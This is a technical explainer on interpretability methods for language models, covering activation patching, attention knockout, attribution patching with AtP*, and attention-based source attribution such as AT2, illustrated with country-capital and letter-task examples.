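Activation patching is now the usual way to measure indirect effects. Suppose we want to know which heads carry the country's name to the end of the country-capital prompt. The original prompt, which researchers call the clean one, ends with "Peru →". A second, "corrupted" prompt is identical except that it ends with "Kenya →". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

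1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference between Lima and Nairobi.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but when the calculation reaches the chosen head, replace that head's output with the saved one. Let the rest of the model continue as normal and record the new logit difference.

The researcher then repeats the third run for every other head. Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the full gap between the two prompts, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. With invented numbers:

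```
clean prompt:       Lima − Nairobi =  4
corrupted prompt:   Lima − Nairobi = −4
one head patched:   Lima − Nairobi =  2
score = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75
```

The numerator is the head's natural indirect effect, and the denominator is the total effect. The corrupted prompt corresponds to the patient without the drug.

A late component's high score can partly reflect the effects of earlier components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its saved value already depends on the head, while restoring the head alone does nothing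 because "Peace" is still missing.

Researchers separate such steps with path patching, which lets a changed activation reach only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position, then moving to single heads, and using path patching last.

### What the score depends on

Patching finds only components that behave differently on the original and corrupted prompts. If Peru is changed to Kenya, a head that carries the task ("name the capital") has nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. If the capitals in the demonstrations are changed to continents, the task heads would stand out, but a head that only copies "Peru" would not. Neither test finds all the heads that matter for the prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", a second prompt about the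 Louvre would pick out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and an Italian translation would pick out the parts that deal with the language.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words instead of swapping the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of patching feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out, though swapping gave the sharper peaks on some arithmetic tasks. In another task, noise made an attention head look harmful even though it is known to help. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces internal states the model doesn't normally encounter, which is again the out-of-distribution objection. They recommend swapping words but don't dismiss the results from noise.

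**The output measure.** Heads add to logits, and the same addition can change a probability by very different amounts. Raising the log-odds of Lima by 2 takes its probability from 0.7% to 4.7% if the log-odds start at −5, but from 27% to 73% if they start at −1. Accuracy is cruder still, since it changes only when a head changes the top answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with swapped words, it detected both heads known to push GPT-2 small away from the right answer, while probability detected only one.

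The logit difference can still mislead. In the example above, a patch that broke the model and gave Lima and Nairobi equal logits would move the difference from −4 to 0 and score 0.5. Checking Lima's logit separately would reveal the problem, because that logit wouldn't have risen.

**The direction.** The three runs above copy clean activations into the corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. They can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run, which they call noising. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how far apart the results can be when a third component needs input from A and B:

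| | Denoise A or B alone | Noise A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B are necessary | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either A or B is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |

The definitions of direct and indirect effects explain this gap. Noising starts from $Y(1, A(1))$ and moves the mediator to $A(0)$, so the answer falls by $Y(1, A(1)) - Y(1, A(0))$, which equals TE − NDE. Denoising gives the NIE. The two directions therefore agree exactly when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl's patient belongs in the first row of the table, because the cure needs both the drug and the aspirin. The redundant France and Japan lines match the second row.

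### Attention knockout and the relay problem

Patching replaces what a component produces. Attention knockout blocks a route between positions, for example from a demonstration to the final arrow. To block position $i$ from reading position $j$, the researcher replaces the query-key score for that pair with minus infinity before the softmax. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ becomes exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. A full test has four steps:

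1. Run the model normally and record the output.
2. Choose the positions that will stop reading (such as the final arrow), the positions they can't read (such as "Japan → Tokyo") and the layers where the block applies.
3. Run the model again with the block in place and record the change.
4. Repeat with a random span of the same length as a control.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, used this procedure on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. They wanted to know why it answers questions about an image less accurately when the question comes before the image. On 250 yes/no examples, they blocked the final position from reading either the question or the image in all 36 layers:

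| Blocked span | Change in accuracy, question first | Change in accuracy, question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

When the question comes first, the final position doesn't seem to read it directly, but some of the question's content could still have reached the answer through the image tokens. These come after the question and can read it, and Abhinandan and colleagues found that a question placed first did change the vectors at the image positions. They acknowledge that their knockout measures only direct reading, and say this is why blocking a route the model uses lowers accuracy only partly.

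This relay problem is probably worse in few-shot prompts, because later demonstrations can carry information from earlier ones. If the position of "Cairo" has already taken in information about Japan and Tokyo, the final arrow can still get that information from there when it is blocked from reading the Japan line. Bakalova and colleagues found that country-capital accuracy depends on connections between demonstrations, which suggests that this does happen.

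One option is to stop every later position from reading the Japan line in any layer. Nothing can then relay the line, but the knockout is the same as masking it and no longer tests a particular route. An intermediate option is to block the final arrow and the later demonstrations from reading the line, first separately and then together, and compare the three changes. If only the combined block has a large effect, the model probably has two usable routes. A knockout that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the source didn't matter, though one that changes the answer is good evidence that the model used the blocked route.

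### Ranking demonstrations with mediation

Mediation analysis normally ranks components, not inputs. The researcher makes one fixed change to the prompt and compares how much of its effect passes through each head. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the total effect doesn't implicate any particular component, because it depends only on the input. Comparing indirect effects across heads, in turn, doesn't show which parts of the prompt mattered. If changing Peru to Kenya has twice the indirect effect through head A as through head B, that doesn't show whether the model learned its task from the France line or the Japan line. The scores that identify function vector heads are also indirect effects, so they have the same limitation.

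To rank demonstrations, the researcher has to change the intervention instead of the mediator. Let $P$ be the original prompt, $P_i$ the prompt with demonstration $i$ swapped for another, and $F$ the logit difference. The score of demonstration $i$ is its total effect,

$$\text{TE}_i = F(P) - F(P_i)$$

which is leave-one-out with replacement instead of deletion. Mediation comes in at the next step, where the routes out of the demonstration become the mediators. Pearl's paper already contains the necessary definition, the path-specific effect, in which the change travels along selected routes while everything else stays as it was.

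For example, to measure how much of demonstration $i$'s effect comes from the final position reading it directly, we run the model on $P_i$ and save the key and value vectors at the demonstration's positions. We then run it on $P$ and let only the final position use the saved vectors, while every other position uses the original ones. The fall in $F$ is the direct effect of the swap. To measure the effect relayed through other positions, we let every position except the final one use the saved vectors, while the final position uses the original vectors at the demonstration's positions.

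```
invented logit differences for a swap of one demonstration
original prompt                                    5
demonstration swapped                             −1    total effect 6
only the final position reads the swapped line     3    direct reading 2
only the other positions read the swapped line     2    relayed part 3
```

In this example, direct reading and relaying account for 5 of the total of 6, and the remaining 1 appears only when both routes change together.

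The choice of replacement matters at least as much for demonstrations as it does for heads. In Ye and colleagues' letter task, the line "vvv → vvvvv" disambiguates the prompt. Swapping it for "vv → vvvv" makes the prompt ambiguous again between adding two letters and doubling. Swapping it for "vvv → vvvvvv" makes the prompt support doubling, which changes the correct answer for "i" from "iii" to "ii". Like replacing "Tokyo" with "Asia", the second swap adds evidence for a different task, so its score will usually be larger. Comparing demonstrations therefore requires applying the same kind of swap to each one.

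The swapped lines should also have the same number of tokens as the originals, since patching matches activations by position. This is easy to arrange with capitals but harder with strings of repeated letters, which a tokenizer may group unpredictably.

### Effects that don't add up and heads that hide each other

Saying that a head "mediates 30% of the effect" makes sense only if direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for attention heads in GPT-2. They explained that this happens when changing a head's weights has the same effect whether the rest of the sentence is the original or the altered one. When they plotted one of these effects against the other for every head and example, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an $R^2$ of 0.78. They call the result surprising for such a nonlinear model, and it may not hold for other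 tasks.

The indirect effects of separate components do not always add up to their joint effect. For heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads at once. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Sums can also be too high, because two components on the same route can each receive credit for the same information. Each indirect effect is therefore better treated as the result of one experiment than as a share of a total, and claims about a group of components should be tested by changing the group together. Shapley averaging over components would produce scores that add up, but it would take much more computation.

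Redundant components are a more serious problem because they can make an important head look unimportant. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* distinguishes two forms. In parallel redundancy, several heads supply the same information at once. In serial redundancy, a later head does nothing relevant until an earlier one fails, and then takes over. Researchers have found such backup heads in GPT-2 small for prompts like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When they ablated a head that copies "Mary" to the output, backup heads started copying it instead.

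Denoising deals with parallel redundancy, because restoring any one of the heads brings back at least part of the answer. It doesn't solve serial redundancy, where a head's role depends on what happened to another head. Heimersheim and Nanda say that backup is usually incomplete, citing a study in which backup components made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect. An ablated head would then still show about 0.3 of its contribution, which is visible if the head has a large effect but could fall below the noise if it is only moderately important.

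Patching several heads together would reveal more, but there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Vig and colleagues used a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that increases the joint effect most. This search can miss two heads that have an effect only together, which patching one head at a time also misses.

### Attribution patching and AtP*

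Even testing components one at a time takes a lot of compute, since each needs its own run of the model. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads, so ranking them for one swap on the 14-token country-capital prompt takes 1,152 patched runs, or 16,128 if the researcher tests each position separately. Doing this for ten demonstrations takes ten times as many runs. There are too many neurons to test this way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position.

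Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient estimate. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the corrupted run and $a'$ its activation in the clean run. Then

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. For example:

```
head output, corrupted run:  (1, 0)
head output, clean run:      (3, 1)
gradient:                    (0.5, 0.2)
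estimate = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2
```

Attribution patching uses the same linear approximation as gradient times input, but the change is the difference between two real activations rather than a move to zero. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components. Nanda estimates that, for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes about 30,000 times less compute than activation patching. Mueller and colleagues point out that the estimate isn't strictly causal, because it doesn't involve running the model with the changed activation.

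Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on the John and Mary task. They were good for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poor for the whole residual stream, where the change is large, and for the first feed-forward block. Normalisation also distorts the estimates for the residual stream, as it does gradient times input. Nanda also noticed a possible advantage. Backup heads respond in a strongly nonlinear way, so the estimate may flag a redundant head as important when real patching shows little effect because the other heads compensate.

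Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with important components that the estimate misses. Researchers can catch an overestimate by actually patching the component, but they will probably never check a component whose estimate is near zero. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these misses.

The first is a saturated softmax. Suppose that patching a key changes its query-key score from 6 to −2, while the scores of the other positions stay the same and together act as a single competing score of 0. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate predicts a fall of 0.02. The AtP* method corrects this by recalculating the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra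 forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs:

```
true effects:   direct 1.0, through later layers −0.8, total 0.2
estimates:      direct 1.0, through later layers −1.0, total 0
```

A moderate error in one term has reduced the whole score to zero. AtP* deals with this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Zeroing the gradient through the layer responsible for the −1.0 changes the estimate to 1.0, so the average is no longer zero.

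They tested both versions on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts resembled the country-capital example, with "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" as the clean prompt and "City: Beijing, Country: China" as the corrupted one. They counted the runs each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the runs for checking candidates by real patching. Attribution patching beat every other method they tried except AtP*, which improved on it. For attention, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

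Their procedure treats the estimates as a shortlist. After patching the top candidates, researchers can patch random subsets of the remaining components to put an upper limit on the size of any effect they missed. This limit holds only at a chosen confidence level and assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues also used real patching as the correct answer in their tests, so AtP* wasn't penalized for overlooking a head that patching also overlooks because a backup head takes over.

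## A small worked example in which the measures disagree

One attention head is enough to show how the three families of measure can rank the same demonstrations differently. Take Ye and colleagues' letter task, with the test item "i" and three demonstrations: A ("aa → aaaa"), B ("hh → hhhh") and C ("vvv → vvvvv"). Only C rules out doubling, so "iii" is right and "ii" is wrong. Suppose that a head at the end of the prompt reads these demonstrations and adds its output directly to the logit difference between "iii" and "ii". With invented numbers:

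| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $a$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value $v$ | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A real value is a vector. Here it is a single number, the amount by which the demonstration would raise the logit difference if the head gave it all of its weight. The head's output is

$$y = \sum_i a_i v_i = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 8 = 2.5$$

### Scoring the three demonstrations

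Raw attention ranks A first, although A adds nothing to the output. Multiplying each weight by its value ranks C first, with products of 0, 0.5 and 2 that add up to 2.5. The norm-based score of Kobayashi and colleagues gives the same numbers, because each weighted vector here is a single nonnegative number.

Gradients can give either ranking. If the weights stay fixed, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $v_i$ is $a_i$, which only reproduces the attention weights. If the values stay fixed, the gradient with respect to $a_i$ is $v_i$. Multiplying each gradient by its own variable gives $a_iv_i$, so gradient times value, gradient times attention weight and weight times value are all the same score for this head. Serrano and Smith included gradient times attention weight among their rankings. Removing weights in that order often changed a classifier's decision after slightly fewer removals than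 removing them in order of the gradient alone.

The weights can't really move one at a time, because they come out of a softmax. Raising the query-key score $z_i$ of one demonstration takes weight from the others, and the slope is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} = a_i(v_i - y)$$

This is −1.25 for A, −0.125 for B and 1.375 for C. More attention to A would lower the output, because A's value is below the current average of 2.5. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) splits the gradient for any input to a head into these two parts, one through the value and one through the weight. Backpropagation to a token's embedding adds them.

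Masking removes a demonstration and lets the softmax share out its weight among the others. The formula for its effect takes three steps:

1. Without demonstration $i$, the sum loses $a_iv_i$ and becomes $y - a_iv_i$.
2. The remaining weights add up to only $1 - a_i$, so the softmax divides each of them by $1 - a_i$. The new output is $(y - a_iv_i)/(1 - a_i)$.
3. The score is the old output minus the new one:

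$$y - \frac{y - a_iv_i}{1 - a_i} = \frac{y(1 - a_i) - y + a_iv_i}{1 - a_i} = \frac{a_i(v_i - y)}{1 - a_i}$$

For A this is 0.5 × (0 − 2.5)/0.5 = −2.5. Without A, the head divides its weight equally between B and C, and its output doubles to 5.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with respect to the value | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 0 | 2 | 8 |
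| Weight times value (same as gradient times value) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient with respect to the query-key score | −1.25 | −0.125 | 1.375 |
| Masking | −2.5 | −0.17 | 1.83 |
| Shapley averaging over maskings | −1.94 | 0.22 | 4.22 |

Calculating the Shapley row also requires an output for a head when every position is masked. A softmax can't produce one, so the calculation assumes the output is zero. Liaw and colleagues avoid the problem by always leaving at least one position unmasked, such as a marker at the beginning of the text.

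A has the largest attention weight, and masking it changes the output most. But A holds the output down, so reading its large weight as support for "iii" would get its role backwards. The sign of B's effect depends on the measure. B adds 0.5 to the sum, yet masking it raises the output from 2.5 to 2.67, because part of its weight then goes to C.

### What counts as zero

Weight times value and masking differ mainly in what they compare a demonstration with. If $\bar v_{-i}$ is the weighted average of the other demonstrations' values, the masking formula is equivalent to

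$$a_i(v_i - \bar v_{-i})$$

Weight times value compares $v_i$ with zero instead, and the zero point can be arbitrary. Suppose we choose a different wrong answer for the logit difference, and this raises all three values by 2. The weighted values change from 0, 0.5 and 2 to 1, 1 and 2.5, so A now ties with B. The masking scores don't change, because $v_i$ and the average of the others rise by the same amount.

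Setting a value to zero while keeping the weights would reproduce the weight-times-value row. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights in their tests because the output would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept only the tokens with the highest weights at every head and measured how many a language model needed to predict text nearly as well as before. Rescaling the remaining weights could substantially reduce that number. In the example, dropping B gives an output of 2 without rescaling and 2.67 with it, which is closer to the original 2.5.

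The two edits measure different things, so neither is correct in general. Zeroing a value measures what the demonstration adds given the head's current attention weights, while masking measures what would happen if the head couldn't attend to the demonstration.

### Swapping the decisive demonstration

We now replace C with "vv → vvvv", which fits both adding two letters and doubling. We assume the new line pushes the logit difference by only 1 and its query-key score is lower by about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). The softmax then gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The values are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which is 1.8 lower than before the swap.

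To find out how much of this came from the weights and how much from the values, we can mix the two prompts, as activation patching does:

| | Values from the ambiguous prompt | Values from the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the ambiguous prompt | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Weights from the original prompt | 0.75 | 2.5 |

Starting from the ambiguous prompt, restoring the original weights adds 0.05 and restoring the original values adds 0.7. Restoring both adds 1.8, so 1.05 appears only when the two change together. This remainder is the interaction:

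$$\sum_i \Delta a_i\,\Delta v_i = (0.25 - 0.1) \times (8 - 1) = 1.05$$

Only C contributes to it, because only C's value changed. In medical statistics, *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls this quantity the "mediated interaction" when the treatment and the mediator affect the outcome jointly. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes the extreme case, using Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug and the proteins it activates in the body. Neither has an effect without the other, so the whole effect comes from their interaction.

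The weights can matter even though restoring them has a tiny effect. This moves 0.15 of the head's attention from A and B, whose average value is 0.67, to the third line. If the third line has a value of 1, the gain is 0.15 × 0.33 = 0.05. If it has a value of 8, the gain is 0.15 × 7.33 = 1.1. The importance of an attention weight therefore depends on the value it multiplies, and a test that changes only the weights can make them look irrelevant.

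Patching in the other direction gives a different answer. Starting from the original prompt, putting in the ambiguous weights causes a drop of 1.1, and putting in the ambiguous values causes a drop of 1.75. These add up to 2.85, which is 1.05 more than the total effect, whereas the two effects measured starting from the ambiguous prompt add up to 1.05 less than the total. The example behaves partly like the circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda use, where the output requires two inputs at once and only one direction of patching finds them both.

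### Dividing up the interaction

Shapley averaging takes the mean of the two directions. The weights get (0.05 + 1.1)/2 = 0.575 and the values get (0.7 + 1.75)/2 = 1.225, which add up to 1.8. Each receives half of the interaction. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-by-two design and formula on real few-shot prompts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) separates queries, keys and values, which requires eight mixtures per head instead of four.

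Financial analysts faced this problem earlier. A portfolio's return is a sum of amounts invested times rates of return, just as a head's output is a sum of weights times values. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe the standard way to compare a portfolio with a benchmark, which has one term for how the manager allocated the money, one for which assets the manager picked, and a "slack" term for the product of the two changes. They consider the slack term uninformative and divide it between the other two. For a product of two quantities, their method, like DeltaTrace, multiplies the change in each by the average of the other.

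Integrated gradients along the straight path between the two prompts does the same. On that path, C's value is 4.5 on average and its weight 0.175:

```
                            A      B       C      total
change in weight × average value     0    −0.1    0.675   0.575
change in value × average weight     0     0      1.225   1.225
```

B gets −0.1 even though its text didn't change, because it has less weight in the original prompt than in the ambiguous one. Sun and Sundararajan proved that this path and Shapley averaging agree only for functions that are linear in each variable separately, apart from terms that involve only one variable. A head's output fits that description if we treat the weights as variables. If the path runs through the query-key scores instead, the softmax makes the weights change nonlinearly along it, and the split becomes about 0.64 for the weights and 1.16 for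 the values. Shapley averaging still gives 0.575 and 1.225, since it uses only the four outputs in the table.

Splitting the interaction in half is a convention that can hide what happened. Attributing 0.575 of the effect to the weights suggests that restoring them would recover 0.575, but it recovers 0.05 or 1.1, depending on the starting point. The four outputs are more informative than the split and take no extra work, so they are worth reporting with it.

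### Why a single gradient falls short

A one-step gradient estimate at the ambiguous prompt gives 0.75, less than half of the true 1.8. Multiplying the changes in the weights by the ambiguous values gives 0.05 of this, and multiplying the changes in the values by the ambiguous weights gives the other 0.7. The softmax correction of Kramár and colleagues doesn't help, because these figures already use the exact change in the weights. The same estimate at the original prompt gives 2.85.

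Sun and Sundararajan show the same failure with a company that buys a foreign good. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final point gives contributions that add up to 130.5.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) split the error of a one-step estimate into a second-order term, which measures how the slopes change over the step, and a smaller remainder. In the example the remainder is zero and the second-order term equals the interaction, 1.05. They divide the size of this term by the size of the estimate to get a warning score, and treat a score near 1 as a sign that the error may be as large as the estimate. Here the score is 1.05/0.75 = 1.4. Adding the term to the estimate takes one more backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that repeats the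 correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82%.

Taking the gradient halfway between the two prompts also works, giving exactly 0.575 and 1.225, because the slopes of a product change at a constant rate along a straight line. Gradients in real networks don't change this regularly, but *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that an estimate built from midpoint gradients came close to the full patching effect.

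Whether the one-step estimate fails depends on where we patch the model. If we patch the head's whole output instead of its weights and values, the estimate is exactly 1.8, because the logit difference is linear in the output. That figure is correct, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the attention weights or the values.

### What the example leaves out

The head here reads only three things. Real heads often put most of their weight on an attention sink. Suppose that a sink with a value of zero takes 0.8 of the weight and the demonstrations share the rest in the same proportions:

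| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times value | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Masking | −0.06 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

The two measures now nearly agree, because most of the weight that masking frees goes to the sink. The large disagreement in the earlier table therefore comes partly from leaving out the sink.

The example also has only one layer, so each value depends on one demonstration. In the letter task, C settles the rule only when compared with another line, so its value of 8 probably contains information that an earlier layer passed on from A or B. Masking A at this head leaves that information in place, but deleting A from the prompt removes any that came from A. If deleting A also lowered C's value from 8 to 5, the output would be 3.5 and A's score would be −1 instead of −2.5.

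Feed-forward blocks can change the scores too. If a later block capped the head's output at 2 units, masking A would have no effect, since 2.5 and 5 are both above the cap. Other heads could also compensate for the change.

The interaction may usually be smaller than it is here. In the example, restoring the values while the weights stay frozen recovers 39% of the effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that freezing the attention weights while patching a whole internal state kept 90% of the effect. That experiment didn't use few-shot prompts built around one decisive line, and in such prompts a larger share of the effect might run through the weights.

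Even an exact calculation for one head may be a poor guide to the model's final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot-control model whose first token is a sink, and compared masking that token with zeroing its value. Masking changed the attention layers' output almost twice as much as zeroing did, by an average of 5.67 against 2.96. But after all the layers and denoising steps, masking had changed the robot's planned actions far less, with a median deviation of 0.036 against 0.238.

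## Tests on documents and reasoning text: when attention predicts the effect of removal

In the one-head example, ranking the three demonstrations by attention weight gave the wrong order. But a real model has hundreds of heads, and some of them may track influence well even if most don't. Researchers have tested this mainly on long documents and on chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They usually check the attention scores by removing text and measuring how the output changes.

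### Average attention

ContextCite, a 2024 method, fits a linear formula to the effects of random removals. Its paper included an early comparison of this kind. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need facts from several documents (HotpotQA), and summaries of news stories. They scored the sentences of the source text, about 166 in an average Wikipedia article and 32 in a news story. They attributed each sentence of the response separately and graded the scores with top-$k$ drop and LDS.

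The attention baseline in the ContextCite paper was the plain average of attention weights over all heads and layers. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. ContextCite needed only 32 removals per response to match or beat every baseline on both models, including gradient norm. Attention rollout was less effective than the plain average, probably because attention sinks absorb more of the total with every layer. Gradient times input was less effective than gradient norm.

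Anyone using average attention on a new model therefore has to check it against the effects of removal first, which requires the extra runs that attention was meant to avoid.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) treated leave-one-out effects as the correct answer and looked for ways to reproduce them with less computation. They measured these effects in two open models with about 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. For each response, they used a statistical outlier test to find the few sentences or paragraphs whose removal had an unusually large effect, and checked how highly each method ranked them.

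AttriBoT combines several shortcuts to speed up leave-one-out. In a decoder-only model, removing the fiftieth sentence doesn't change any calculation for the first 49, so the software can store those results and reuse them. This should halve the computation, and in practice it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster. Another shortcut is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs whose removal matters most, such as two out of ten. The last shortcut uses a smaller model from the same family to estimate how likely the large model's response is with and without each sentence.

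Together these made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. On all three question-answering datasets, no baseline was as accurate as AttriBoT while using as little compute. The baselines included attention weights summed over all heads and layers, gradient norm and ContextCite.

When Liu and colleagues checked these shortcuts, the effect of removing a whole HotpotQA paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. Overdetermination, the problem with the France and Japan lines, must therefore be fairly rare within these paragraphs. Scores from a 1-billion-parameter model also correlated at 0.88 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94. If such different models rely on the same sentences, those are probably the sentences that contain the answer. A method can then do well on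 this test by finding relevant text, even if it captures nothing about how the model works.

### AT2: one coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, went back to attention weights and asked whether the failures came from the weights or from the averaging. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ and scores a source $s$ (a token, sentence or passage) as

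$$\tau_s = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,\Big(\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j \in Y}\sum_{i\in s} a^{l,h}_{ji}\Big)$$

The part in brackets is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response $Y$. If all the coefficients are equal, AT2 is the same as average attention, and that is where training starts. It then goes as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's responses.
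2. For each one, mask every context token with probability one half and record the probability of a sentence in the response. Do this 32 times.
3. For each masked version, predict the effect by adding up the scores $\tau$ of the tokens that remain.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the recorded probabilities, converted to log-odds.

A small example shows what the coefficients can do. Suppose that masking sentence A would change the response a lot and masking sentence B would hardly matter. With invented attention weights:

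```
                          sentence A   sentence B
head 1                       0.30         0.02
head 2                       0.05         0.25
head 3                       0.05         0.25
average of the heads         0.13         0.17
coefficients 1, 0 and 0      0.30         0.02
```

The average ranks B first, although head 1 had the right order all along.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite needs to attribute 2,000 responses with 32 removals each. After that, attribution needs no removals. On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass. That includes recomputing the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store.

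Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on documents and reasoning text. For documents, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets. For reasoning, they used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small model that writes out its thoughts, and asked which of those thoughts led to its final response. They used two reasoning datasets, one with questions about passages of text and the other with questions about opinions on world affairs. They graded every method with top-5 drop and LDS on 400 test examples from each dataset.

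AT2 beat both average attention and gradient norm on both kinds of text, and did about as well as surrogate models fitted separately to each response using many removals. This was also true for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did badly, so that model's attention weights did contain the information, but averaging them had hidden it. Coefficients fitted on a general collection of instructions did about as well as those fitted on the dataset in question, and coefficients fitted on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

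AT2 learns one number per attention head, which makes 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B, and uses the same numbers for every text. These numbers can't capture the content of a particular document, so if AT2 predicts which sentences matter, most of the information must come from the attention weights.

The heads look plausible. In one example, the model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini attended to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to apparently unrelated words. The largest coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were in the middle layers, whereas those for the other two models were spread more evenly. That may partly explain why averaging over all layers fails for the Phi models.

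AT2 has limits that better coefficients wouldn't fix. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that it adds up separate scores, so it can't represent interactions between tokens. They also note that a model attends to whatever helps it assign probabilities to all possible next words. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the attention weights don't show which evidence supported the word it produced.

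### The same method on images

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, blocked random sets of regions from the model's attention, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict the effect. Fitting took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, averaged over five kinds of task:

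| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient with respect to the image | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| One learned coefficient per head | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The learned coefficients greatly improved attention but only matched the best of the slower methods, so their advantage over those methods is speed.

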